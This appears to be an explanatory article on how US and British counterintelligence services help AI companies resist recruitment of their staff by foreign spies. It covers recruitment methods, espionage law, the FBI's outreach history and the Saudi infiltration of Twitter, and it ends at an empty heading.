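# State counterintelligence support for AI companies against human recruitment and espionage

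## What counterintelligence support is and why AI staff are targets

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, understanding and stopping the activities of foreign intelligence services. Governments do it mainly to protect their own secrets, but they also help protect private companies whose technology other states want, which now include companies that develop artificial intelligence. This help ranges from public warnings about fake recruiters to criminal investigations of employees. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads this work in the United States, and the Security Service (MI5) leads it in Britain.

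Baker (2018), a former general counsel of the FBI, made an early case in *Artificial Intelligence* for treating AI as a counterintelligence problem. He argued that talented people in the field are exceedingly rare and therefore highly valuable, so security officials have to think about the people and money around a system as well as the machine. He also said plainly that security services face too many adversaries and have too much to protect, so they have to set priorities, and that the other side wins too often.

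In 2023 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, named AI among the technologies that Chinese spies were after, and told people at the cutting edge that "geopolitics is interested in you", as Clinical Trials Arena reported. By December 2026 the list of suspects had grown to include Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency summary of a New York Times investigation. The summary describes spies targeting the leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. The Times drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, which are good evidence that the companies feel under pressure but weaker evidence of how fast the attempts are growing, because interviews don't measure the number of attempts. Meanwhile, AI companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire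 from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

### What an employee can give away

An intruder in a company's network can copy files such as source code, documents and possibly a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work). An employee can supply information that is hard to find in files, and can answer a buyer's follow-up questions. She can explain which parts of an unpublished training method matter and which are leftovers, and describe what the team tried and dropped. Failed experiments are rarely published, and a rival who hears of them can avoid months of work and large computing costs. She may also know what the next model is for, when it is due and which suppliers the company is pursuing.

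Credentials join the human route to the technical one. An engineer who hands over a password saves the intruder the trouble of breaking in.

A target need not be senior. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) concludes from the Soviet text that access is often worth more than job title. At an AI company, that would make contractors, assistants and the people who run the computing clusters potential targets. The information they pass on need not look secret either. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* quotes guidance from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organizations on physical and personnel security, that a person's insights and contacts can form "pieces of the jigsaw".

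### How recruitment works

Human recruitment means persuading, paying, deceiving or pressuring a person with access into passing on information. Intelligence officers learn it as a cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's article in the CIA's journal, lists six stages: spotting a person with useful access, assessing them, developing the relationship, recruiting them, handling them, and either passing them to another officer or breaking off contact. The article is about Americans recruiting foreigners, but the KGB manual describes much the same gradual process for Soviet officers.

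While assessing a potential recruit, the officer looks for a motive. The old CIA mnemonic is MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego, and Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, most of whom gave money as their only or main reason. That finding may not apply well to AI, where many senior researchers are already very well paid. A grievance over credit or a belief that research should be open could be easier to exploit. Burkett thinks the mnemonic is no longer useful and gives more weight to ordinary influence, such as returned favors, liking, and small commitments that lead to larger ones.

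An invented case shows how this might happen at an AI company. Helen works on training methods at a mid-sized firm in California. She answers an advertisement for part-time "technology analysts" from a consultancy that gives an address in Singapore. The recruiters sort the applications by likely access and put hers at the top (spotting). In a video interview, a friendly man asks which team she sits in, who decides what it works on, and whether she is happy there (assessing). He commissions a trial paper on the AI chip market, using only public sources, and pays her $400 within a day. He commissions a second paper and compliments her work (cultivating). Then he says the client wants something that isn't in the press. They move to an encrypted messaging app, and he pays her $1,500 to compare how the big laboratories train their models. He offers $4,000 for the next paper, which is to cover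 what her own team tried last year and gave up on (asking). After that he sends questions every month, tells her to photograph her screen rather than forward files, and pays from accounts in names she doesn't recognize (handling).

Nobody in this story asks Helen to spy. Older guidance from the Defense Security Service (DSS), then the Pentagon's industrial security agency, assumed that the target would receive a recognizable offer. According to DSS, by the time the offer comes, the officer is fairly confident of the answer and the target is probably aware that something dubious is going on. Online, the officer can split one alarming question into a series of small ones. According to the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), by the time people realize that the client is not genuine, they have often already shared things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

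Most of Helen's story follows a real warning. On 3 June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint bulletin about China's military intelligence. UK Defence Journal's *Five Eyes warn of Chinese spies posing as job recruiters* (2026) describes the ranking of applicants, the virtual interview, the trial report, the encrypted app, and payments of a few hundred to several thousand dollars that rise with the sensitivity of the material. China's Foreign Ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated". The same month the Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 websites belonging to sham consulting firms, which had used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities and had advertised on job sites such as Upwork and Wellfound. The operators deny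 that any foreign government was involved. Both the bulletin and the seizures concerned people with government information, especially security clearance holders, and neither singled out AI engineers.

The FBI itself linked recruitment to company secrets in an eight-minute video interview with Roman Rozhavsky, assistant director of its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, which the FBI (2026) posted on a military media site on 23 March. The law firm Steptoe gives the fullest account. Rozhavsky describes AI-generated personas and online consulting companies that start with a harmless research paper and move on to classified data or a company's proprietary information. He counts source code and research data among the targets. In a 30 April summary written by an AI system, Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), he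 calls this "virtual recruitment" and says that AI has removed the odd phrasing that used to give such approaches away.

According to the same summary, he also offered the rule of thumb that whoever writes to ask for a white paper or some consulting is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". That can hardly be right for AI staff, because investors, headhunters and market research firms ask engineers for paid advice all the time, and an employee who took the rule literally would have to report most of them. The signs that appear later are more useful: an unnamed client, a move to an encrypted app, and offers of more money for information that is less public.

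AI may also widen the range of people worth targeting. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the US think tank SCSP, argues that AI can manage hundreds of these cultivating conversations at once, which no human officer could do. This is a claim about what AI can do, not a record of actual cases. If it is right, a junior engineer at a twenty-person startup, who once would not have been worth an officer's time, becomes worth approaching.

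### Planted, self-motivated and coerced insiders

An insider is anyone with authorized access to a company's premises, systems or information. Helen is an employee who joined honestly and was later recruited to spy, so a background check at hiring would have found nothing.

A planted employee takes a job to get access to information, so the main defense is screening at hiring. Rozhavsky described foreign workers who get remote jobs at US companies, often under stolen identities, while accomplices in the United States supply computers or network connections that hide the workers' location. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) reports an official warning from early 2026 that foreign intelligence services were relying less on hacking and more on ordinary business processes, such as hiring.

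Some employees steal files without being recruited, because they are leaving for a competitor, want to found a company, or hope to sell the files. A security service that watches foreign intelligence officers may not detect such a thief until he contacts one. After that, he may not stay independent for long. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. According to Burkett, the KGB officer there paid him, made no threats, talked only about keeping him safe, and got a handwritten list of names.

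Coercion threatens something or someone the employee fears losing, such as parents who still live under the government in question, a passport that its consulate must renew, or a visa that depends on keeping the job. The government may first pressure a relative, who passes the request along. Burkett writes that people forced into spying rarely make good agents, because they are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment, and that CIA training discourages coercion. Other services may see it differently. A coerced employee is a victim who might come forward, but is less likely to if the company treats everyone with family abroad as a suspect.

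Some pressure on staff involves no recruitment. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian national, over what they call a state-sponsored operation to harass employees of a technology and defense company that had helped Ukraine. *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026) reports that he is accused of watching staff and their homes, and that his contacts told him to photograph employees' laptops in a coffee shop near the Palo Alto office.

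### Who offers what

Besides the FBI, two US bodies help companies with counterintelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), writes guidance. ODNI lists a 2025 bulletin on protecting technology startups, the Secure Innovation security advice for emerging technology companies, and several guides to insider threat programs, which cover vetting, monitoring, reporting and responding to harmful acts by insiders. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) looks after companies that do classified work, and DCSA's *Counterintelligence and Insider Threat* describes its task as finding and disrupting foreign intelligence threats to them. In Britain, according to MI5's *Resources and Links*, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises businesses on physical and personnel security,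 while the National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks on networks.

| Kind of help | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns | FBI, US counterintelligence center | MI5, NPSA |
| General briefings | FBI field offices; DCSA for cleared companies | NPSA |
| Specific warnings | FBI; DCSA for cleared companies | MI5 |
| Vetting help | Government checks for classified work; some help for AI companies promised in 2026 | Government checks for classified work; NPSA advice on screening |
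| Insider threat guidance | US counterintelligence center; DCSA for cleared companies | NPSA |
| Investigation and prosecution | FBI, Justice Department | MI5 and police, Crown Prosecution Service |

A public campaign can reach anyone, but it doesn't tell particular people that they are targets. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), for example, points job seekers to guidance. In a specific warning, or defensive briefing, the service tells a person or organization that it is or may be a target so that it can protect itself. The service must already have some information and be willing to reveal it. An ordinary relationship with a field office falls between the two. According to Citizen Portal, Rozhavsky said the FBI would meet local companies, take leads from them and give assistance. Private employers get the least support with vetting, though IANS reports that a presidential memorandum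 of June 2026 directed agencies to help willing AI companies with it.

### Cleared companies and the rest

How much of this support a company receives depends a good deal on whether it is part of cleared industry, the companies licensed to hold US classified information. Each cleared company has an assigned agency, usually DCSA, and has reporting duties. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, it must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations, with a copy to its agency. It must also send the agency suspicious contact reports, which cover attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to draw information out of an employee with access to classified material. DCSA (2021) gives examples such as a business contact who asks about an employee's coworkers or wants information outside the scope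 of the contract. Cleared companies and universities filed more than 22,000 such reports in fiscal 2025, according to IANS.

An AI company with no classified work has none of these duties and no government agency assigned to it. It can choose whether to contact the FBI. Some AI companies do hold clearances for government contracts. At those companies, the rule on suspicious contacts protects cleared staff and cleared premises, so it may not cover a stranger who asks an uncleared employee about training methods. The duty to report possible espionage to the FBI is broader and would still apply.

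The rule cites court decisions under which a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report that the government requires. A company that reports voluntarily can't count on that protection, so its lawyers may well tell it to wait until it is sure.

### The two crimes

US law has two crimes for stealing a company's secrets. Both turn on the trade secret, which is, broadly, information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. For trade secret theft, section 1832 of the federal criminal code, the Justice Department's *1129. Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832* lists what prosecutors must prove:

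1. The defendant stole the information, or obtained, destroyed or conveyed it without the owner's permission.
2. The defendant knew that it was proprietary.
3. It was in fact a trade secret.
4. The defendant intended to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner.
5. The defendant knew or intended that the owner would suffer injury.
6. The secret related to a product in interstate or foreign commerce.

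Economic espionage, section 1831, shares the first three elements. In place of the others, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, an organization it substantially controls, or its agent. The benefit need not be economic. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction, adds that the information need not have been a real trade secret if the charge is attempt or conspiracy, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was. Investigators can therefore build such a case around harmless documents. The Justice Department's *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, says that economic espionage charges also need approval from the head of the department's National Security Division. For trade secret theft, the manual only urges prosecutors to consult specialists.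 In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of both crimes.

Britain's *National Security Act 2023* has a counterpart to the offence of economic espionage. It covers anyone who obtains or discloses a trade secret without authority, if there is a defined link to a foreign power. The offence applies even if the person didn't know they lacked authority, as long as they reasonably should have known.

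Helen could well be charged with trade secret theft, since the beneficiary can be anyone other than her employer. Economic espionage would be much harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that she knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and she thought she was selling to a consultancy in Singapore.

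## FBI outreach to industry from the Cold War to the 2010s

Neither of these crimes existed in federal law before 1996. During the Cold War, a company like Helen's, with valuable commercial secrets but no government contracts, would have heard little from the FBI, whose agents warned the firms that built weapons and held classified papers. The government had begun advising industry before the Cold War. Batvinis recounts in *The Future of FBI Counterintelligence* that in 1939 it started a plant protection program to tighten security at American factories, which covered workers as well as buildings.

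### DECA and the defense contractors

In testimony to a House subcommittee, senior FBI official Waguespack (2001, *FBI's ANSIR Program*) dated the bureau's modern awareness work to the early 1970s. The FBI called the program Developing Espionage and Counterintelligence Awareness (DECA). Its first purpose was to protect classified information, government property and government personnel.

DECA agents visited Americans whom foreign intelligence officers might approach, rather than watching the officers and their embassies. Freddie Capps, the program's national coordinator, explained the method in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin's *Focus on Foreign Counterintelligence* (1991). Each of the FBI's 56 field offices had a coordinator, whose main job was to visit firms with classified contracts and tell them what foreign services were currently doing. The program also supplied slides, literature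 and videos, including one video that the FBI had made with Hughes Aircraft. In 1988 the FBI, the Pentagon's Defense Investigative Service and 11 defense contractors formed a council to share such materials, so that companies didn't each have to produce their own.

The FBI wanted reports in return. Capps's example is a Maryland state trooper who noticed a car with diplomatic plates driving slowly along a highway at six o'clock on a Saturday morning in January 1980. He followed it and stopped it when it sped up and ran a stop sign. The driver, a Soviet diplomat, said he was going fishing but had no fishing gear. The trooper's dispatcher called the State Department and found nobody available at that hour, so the trooper wrote a warning, let the man go, and later told the security police at a nearby air base. In 1985 the FBI learned that the driver, whom it already knew to be a KGB officer,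 had been one of Navy spy John Walker's handlers. Capps attributed the missed chance to bad luck. But the trooper had done everything an awareness program could have taught him to do, and it made no difference because nobody who knew the driver's background was available to take the call.

DECA grew large. In fiscal years 1993 and 1994 the FBI briefed almost 20,000 companies and nearly a quarter of a million of their staff, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1995). That is about a dozen people per company, and three or four companies a week for each field office. The report describes briefings tailored to each company's needs, which must have been difficult at that pace. A coordinator could warn employees and leave pamphlets, but could hardly learn enough about a company's research to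 tell which parts a foreign intelligence service would want.

Defensive briefings, by contrast, responded to specific threats. When an intelligence agency learned that a foreign government was targeting a particular company, it told the FBI. The National Counterintelligence Center wrote that the FBI "may inform" the company, so the company had no right to a warning. The FBI might also brief the appropriate people there and work with them against the threat. The CIA generally coordinated with the FBI before notifying a company itself. Despite DECA's visits, government contractors still received the vast majority of the threat information that went to industry.

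### From classified contracts to commercial secrets

By 1991 the FBI had begun to extend DECA to firms without classified contracts and to the general public, according to Capps. He argued that the theft of an unclassified technology could damage a company badly enough to endanger national security. He also feared that audiences would stop paying attention. In a June 1989 poll, 65 percent of Americans no longer saw the Soviet Union as an immediate threat, and Capps believed that people were reporting fewer suspicious incidents as a result, though he gave no count of reports.

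In February 1996, FBI director Louis Freeh argued for protecting commercial secrets before two Senate panels. He said counterintelligence had traditionally dealt with military, ideological and subversive threats, partly because the United States had been so far ahead of everyone else economically. The FBI was now investigating economic espionage by 23 countries, he said, including some longtime allies. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, devoted its statement for the Senate Intelligence Committee that day to the threat from allies.

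Several of Freeh's examples involved people with legitimate access. Between 1986 and 1990, a scientist at the contractor SAIC sold four foreign companies computer codes developed for missile defense. Recon Optical, a maker of surveillance cameras near Chicago, let three foreign air force officers work in its plant under a contract with their government. When the deal collapsed in 1986, security guards caught the officers leaving with boxes of documents, some of which described plans to steal the company's technology. In another case, a foreign intelligence service recruited two people just before they left to study in the United States. Both later took jobs at US firms and spied on their employers, and each worked for the service for 20 years.

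Freeh said that neither the FBI nor the intelligence agencies had systematically evaluated the cost of economic espionage, and that private estimates tended to come from small, unrepresentative samples. He still cited an estimate of nearly $100 billion a year, which a law journal had attributed to a White House office. The FBI's entry in PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998), an official review of government briefings, gives the same figure without his reservations.

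The FBI adjusted its priorities accordingly. Its counterintelligence strategy was based on the National Security Threat List, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Awareness of National Security Issues and Response* describes as it stood in January 1998. One part was a classified list of hostile powers. The other listed kinds of activity, including economic espionage, that the FBI would investigate whichever country was behind them. This made an ally's attempt to steal a company's unclassified designs a matter for counterintelligence agents.

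Prosecutors still lacked a suitable law. As Freeh explained, they relied on statutes that Congress had written for other crimes. The Interstate Transportation of Stolen Property Act was aimed at the "roving criminal" with a car, and a court had held that it applied only to physical goods. Mail fraud required use of the mail, and wire fraud required an intent to defraud. If an employee copied a program and the owner still had the original, it was not even clear that this was theft. Later that year, Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, which created the two crimes and gave the FBI primary jurisdiction over them.

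The Act also gave FBI agents something to offer companies besides advice. Companies had been reluctant to publicize thefts because the news could hurt their share price and customers' confidence. The FBI's Denver office said that under the new law, victims no longer had to reveal the stolen information in court, and that more companies were coming forward.

### ANSIR's faxes and e-mails

In the 1990s the FBI renamed DECA the Awareness of National Security Issues and Response (ANSIR) program and extended it to a much wider audience. Waguespack gave three reasons: foreign services had begun targeting unclassified commercial information, the terrorist threat had grown, and companies needed quick warning of computer intrusions and viruses. ANSIR therefore sent out alerts on other subjects as well as espionage.

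The main change was in how the FBI delivered its warnings, which it began sending by fax in 1995. Each field office could fax up to 500 recipients at least once a month, so the network could reach about 25,000 companies. E-mail followed within a couple of years, and the FBI told PERSEREC that it expected to reach more than 100,000 recipients that way. By April 2001 it had just over 30,000 subscribers, though large companies forwarded the messages to many more people. The FBI sent 63 advisories in 2000, all unclassified, and let subscribers choose among 17 sectors.

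A single supervisor ran ANSIR from headquarters, and the field office coordinators were to spend no more than a tenth of their time on it. With one coordinator per office, that comes to the equivalent of fewer than six full-time agents for the whole country. The FBI gave the job to working agents because, Waguespack said, companies preferred to discuss national security with someone who had operational experience.

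Businesses could also ask the FBI for more than e-mail. The Los Angeles Times' *Answers at ANSIR*, a short guide from 1999, told companies to call the nearest field office and ask for its coordinator, who could explain espionage techniques and help them judge whether they were vulnerable. But Waguespack told Congress that the FBI lacked the resources to evaluate a private company's premises, staff or information security, and he referred companies to private security firms for that. A large manufacturer could easily pay for such advice, but a small technology company might have had nobody whose job was to read the alerts.

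### What the audiences thought

The 1998 review is the most thorough public assessment of these efforts from the period. PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center, examined the awareness programs of 31 agencies, including the FBI, for the board that set national counterintelligence policy. Its researchers and consultants observed 61 briefings, surveyed 1,401 people who had attended one, and interviewed 60 senior company representatives, mostly security directors. They concluded that the programs were generally effective. In the survey, 74 percent of ratings were "excellent" or "above average", and the observers' ratings were nearly as high.

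These ratings show that people liked the briefings, but not whether they went on to report suspicious approaches or turn them down. Five focus groups provided slightly more direct evidence of the briefings' effects, though the researchers deliberately picked good briefings for them, from large agencies with well-developed programs. All five groups agreed that the briefing had convinced them the threat was real. Three said it had helped them recognize the signs of foreign interest, and three said it had persuaded them to report incidents. Only one group thought it would deter anyone from spying. Some participants said little could stop a person who had already decided to spy, and some feared that a briefing might help a spy avoid detection.

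The briefings were also weak on the most common kind of spy. According to the review, most recent espionage was committed by insiders who had volunteered, yet only a quarter of the briefing scripts and slides its experts examined put any emphasis on insiders and volunteers. A company that learned from this material would have guarded more against strangers at trade fairs than against its own disgruntled engineers.

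Company security chiefs complained instead about a lack of detail. Fifty-eight percent named the FBI as a source of threat information, more than named any other body, but they wanted to know which technologies foreign services were after, in which industries and regions, and ideally whether their own company was a target. Several thought the government was holding back. One Army presentation impressed the reviewers because it gave this kind of detail about targets and countries, but it was classified Secret. About a quarter of the companies also used commercial threat services, and many of the 60 worried about protecting proprietary information as they moved into foreign markets. All 60 worked for the federal government, so the review offers little evidence of how ANSIR served the ordinary businesses it had been widened to reach.

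### Counterterrorism and the rebuilding of counterintelligence

By 2001 the FBI was also encouraging companies to share information with one another. InfraGard, an initiative of the bureau's National Infrastructure Protection Center, let businesses and public bodies exchange reports of computer intrusions, weaknesses in their systems and physical threats to infrastructure. It was still small, with 518 members in 56 chapters.

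After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI's new director, Robert Mueller, moved resources into counterterrorism. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* describes the effect on counterintelligence, drawing on a 2005 internal FBI document and interviews with the officials who later rebuilt the program. The officials had an obvious interest in overstating how bad the program was before they rebuilt it and how much it recovered, but their account is detailed.

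By their account, the decline began well before the attacks. Freeh had asked Congress for a law against economic espionage, but he had also sent most headquarters supervisors to work on street investigations, which hurt spy cases that involved several field offices. When headquarters sent agents to New Mexico to investigate a suspected theft of nuclear weapon designs from Los Alamos, local supervisors reassigned them to gangs, fugitives and crimes on tribal lands. A retired agent told The Bulwark that managers in some offices used counterintelligence as a place to put people they couldn't use anywhere else.

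In November 2001, Mueller put David Szady, a veteran of the FBI's work in Silicon Valley, in charge of counterintelligence. Szady asked for 225 agents from the criminal division, enough to give every field office a counterintelligence squad. Counterintelligence training at the FBI academy went from three hours to three weeks.

He also changed the squads' task. There were far too many possible collectors to follow, so agents were to find out what was worth stealing in their own territory and protect it, under the slogan "know your domain". The Salt Lake City office, for example, had not known that the Navy was testing secret submarine designs on a lake in Idaho. After learning of the tests, the FBI warned the researchers there that a bartender or ski instructor who took an unusual interest in their work might be gathering intelligence. In Wausau, Wisconsin, agents worked with a company that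 sold carbon fiber tubing abroad and had drawn the attention of Chinese and Iranian spies. Together they set up "tripwires", arrangements to flag suspicious purchases.

This was more useful than a mass e-mail because an agent had first worked out what the company had and who might want it. It also took far more of the agent's time, and it required companies and universities to trust the FBI, which they often didn't. Executives worried that a visible FBI presence would frighten investors or disturb their trade with China. Universities remembered COINTELPRO, the 1960s program in which the FBI surveilled and harassed civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. They also had a more recent grievance, the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Investigators leaked his name to the press, mishandled evidence and brought charges they couldn't prove. Lee, who said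 the government had singled him out for his ethnicity, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. An employer who had followed the case could reasonably wonder what would happen to a Chinese-born colleague after a call to the FBI.

The rebuilt program's one well-known success with a contractor's employee began in 2003, when another intelligence agency told the FBI that someone at a California company was leaking Navy secrets to China. Agents secretly searched the home of Chi Mak, an engineer who worked on naval propulsion, and found restricted technical documents. A jury convicted him in 2007. The tip did not come from industry outreach, but the FBI used what it had learned about Chinese spies' methods to tell other companies what to look for.

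The FBI's *ANSIR Advisory* (2003) announced on 17 April that ANSIR's e-mail service was suspended until further notice. The service was suspended because the FBI was combining the work of its outreach programs, including InfraGard, and its managers were reviewing what part ANSIR should play in protecting critical national assets alongside the new Department of Homeland Security. The coordinators stayed in place, so companies could still telephone their field offices, but they no longer received the e-mail alerts.

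### The business and academic alliances

By 2009 the FBI had gathered its counterintelligence outreach into the Domain Program, named after Szady's slogan. The FBI described much sensitive research as unclassified, but its Business Alliance was for cleared defense contractors, the same kind of company that DECA had started with. Agents taught these firms about the threat, gave them intelligence they could act on, and expected more and better reports in return.

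The Academic Alliance had two levels. Nationally, an advisory board of university presidents and chancellors met regularly with the FBI's leaders, partly to explain academic openness and international collaboration to them. Locally, the heads of field offices met the heads of nearby colleges to discuss threats to the colleges' research. Both levels put FBI officials in touch with administrators, so a graduate student who received an odd consulting offer would hear about the risk only if the administrators passed the message on.

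For a commercial technology company without a clearance, the closest equivalent to these alliances was InfraGard, which by then ran a website for defense contractors, industry and academia on protecting research. Any company could also ask the FBI for a talk. In a later account of its work on economic espionage, the FBI says that no industry is immune and that its counterintelligence staff produce training materials, speak at conferences and visit companies. In January 2017, the FBI's counterintelligence strategy still included partnerships with businesses and universities.

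Companies still complained about the quality of the information they received. In July 2015 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of the FBI's cyber program, which deals with hacking and is separate from counterintelligence, though it often contacts the same firms. The Washington Times (2015) reported that both sides told the auditors that sharing information remained a challenge, partly because companies were wary of giving the FBI sensitive material. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Feds Still Not Sharing Intel Widely Enough Years After 9/11* quotes the inspector general, apparently from the same audit, as saying that companies found reporting to the FBI "akin to sending information into a black hole", because they often never learned what became of it. The information the FBI gave them was often old, short on context or already known to them.

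The lack of response was damaging because the FBI relied on companies to report voluntarily. A security manager who hears nothing back after sending in reports has little reason to send more.

In September 2022, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that US counterintelligence was not equipped for a rival that used students, businesses and researchers as well as professional spies, according to *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article recommends a closer partnership between government, industry and universities. The FBI had been trying to build such a partnership, under various names, for about 50 years.

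## Saudi agents at Twitter and the limits on warning an employer

In late 2015 the FBI suspected a particular engineer at Twitter of passing users' private details to Saudi Arabia, so it could give the company a more specific warning than a talk or an e-mail alert. The Saudis wanted to know who was behind anonymous accounts that criticized the royal family. AI companies hold comparable records on their chatbot users, and some of their engineers need similar access to keep the service running.

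### How the Saudis approached two employees

The most detailed account is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019). A complaint needs to show only probable cause. Of the three men accused in this one, Ahmad Abouammo has stood trial, but Ali Alzabarah and Ahmed Almutairi have not.

Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news presenter's account, and the request went to him. A month later a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for Saudi entrepreneurs. Bader Binasaker, also known as Bader al-Asaker, was among the visitors on 13 June. The appeals court's opinion in the case, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), calls him the "right-hand-man" of Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown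 prince.

The two men met again in London that December, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Within a week Abouammo had looked up the e-mail address behind @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with over a million followers that published allegations of royal corruption. He returned to the account repeatedly over the next ten weeks and also looked up a second one. Binasaker sent three payments of $100,000. The first two, in February and July 2015, went to a bank account in Lebanon, and the third went to Abouammo's own company in January 2016, eight months after he left Twitter.

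Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker, and the trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he saw, though there was a good deal of circumstantial evidence. The defense argued that the watch was a generous business gift and that keeping the Saudis happy was Abouammo's job. According to Courthouse News' *Trial of ex-Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia opens*, his lawyer also told the jury that in November 2014 the FBI had hosted a meeting between Saudi officials and Twitter's leaders about terrorist threats on the platform. If so, the FBI was helping to press Twitter to be more responsive to the Saudi government only weeks before Binasaker handed over the watch.

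Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, was a site reliability engineer who helped keep the service running. Abouammo later told FBI agents that he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials. Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media marketing company, called Alzabarah in February 2015, received his résumé three days later and took him to dinner. In May, Alzabarah told his wife that a royal office had asked him to come to Washington. He flew there and back within a day.

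He began looking up accounts a week later, according to Wu. Between 21 May and 18 November he opened the records of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 whose details Saudi police had requested from Twitter through its emergency procedure. On 6 June he viewed four accounts around midday. By that evening Binasaker had saved a note with one user's probable name and age and another's movements between Turkey and Iraq.

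Wu describes no payment to Alzabarah, so a company that watched only for unexplained wealth would probably have missed him. In notes on his phone, Alzabarah wondered whether he could claim a Saudi reward for information about terrorism, complained of getting no credit, and asked for a permanent job and help with his father's problem.

Twitter could have caught Alzabarah without the FBI. Neither his job nor Abouammo's required looking up users' private data, though Alzabarah may have kept an old permission for the internal tool that displayed it. He opened about 5,500 records on 14 June, and nearly six months passed before anyone at the company confronted him. A former colleague of Abouammo's told reporters for BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter* that the company had not prepared its staff for approaches by governments.

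### The warning and Alzabarah's flight

Only journalists have described what officials told Twitter. Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that Western officials warned the company in late 2015 that Alzabarah had grown close to Saudi intelligence agents and had agreed to spy on several accounts.

Hope and Scheck (2020), in an extract from their book *Blood and Oil*, give a fuller account. US intelligence picked up Alzabarah and Binasaker's communications over an open phone line and e-mail. The tip went to the Justice Department and then to the FBI in San Francisco. An agent went to Twitter's headquarters, told the company's lawyers that they had a mole, and asked them not to tip off Alzabarah because the investigation was at an early stage. The lawyers confronted him the following afternoon. Hope and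 Scheck attribute this to the lawyers' distrust of law enforcement, and say that Justice Department officials were livid. Their source for that reaction is unnamed, and Twitter declined to comment, so the account lacks the company's own explanation. Wu's statement doesn't mention a warning.

She gives a detailed timeline starting on 2 December. Alzabarah admitted looking at accounts without authorization and said he had been curious. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out at about half past four. That evening an associate drove him around his neighborhood while they tried to reach Binasaker by phone. Shortly after midnight the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles called Alzabarah. At seven in the morning he boarded a flight to Los Angeles with his wife and daughter, waited there for more than six hours, and left for Saudi Arabia at three in the afternoon. He e-mailed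 his resignation from the plane.

Alzabarah was therefore in the United States for more than 22 hours after leaving the building. The FBI was watching him for at least part of that time, since Wu bases her timeline partly on the bureau's "contemporaneous observations". Legal Dive reported that Abouammo's lawyer told the jury the government had let Alzabarah flee while he was under surveillance. Agents may not have had grounds to arrest him that night, because much of the evidence in the complaint came from later searches. But they had warned Twitter about him, and they seem to have had no plan for what would happen if the company acted on the warning.

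Leaving Alzabarah's access in place to help a prosecution would have been hard to defend, because it would also have left Twitter's users at risk. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account and tortured him with electric shocks and beatings. He has since disappeared. But Twitter could have removed Alzabarah's access without confronting him. A general clean-up of permissions, like the one it carried out afterwards, might have removed his access along with that of many others and given him no particular reason to run.

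Prosecutors lost the defendant because of the confrontation, but the evidence survived. The FBI found his messages about the Washington trip on the laptop Twitter had taken from him, along with traces of connections to the network of Almutairi's company in Saudi Arabia.

Twitter sent safety alerts to dozens of the users whose accounts he had checked. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident with asylum in Canada, told BuzzFeed News that the closest thing to an explanation he received was a February 2016 e-mail about a "bug" that had exposed his details. After prosecutors announced the charges in 2019, Twitter publicly thanked the FBI and the Justice Department for their support, according to The Register (2019).

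### Abouammo's trial and the Supreme Court

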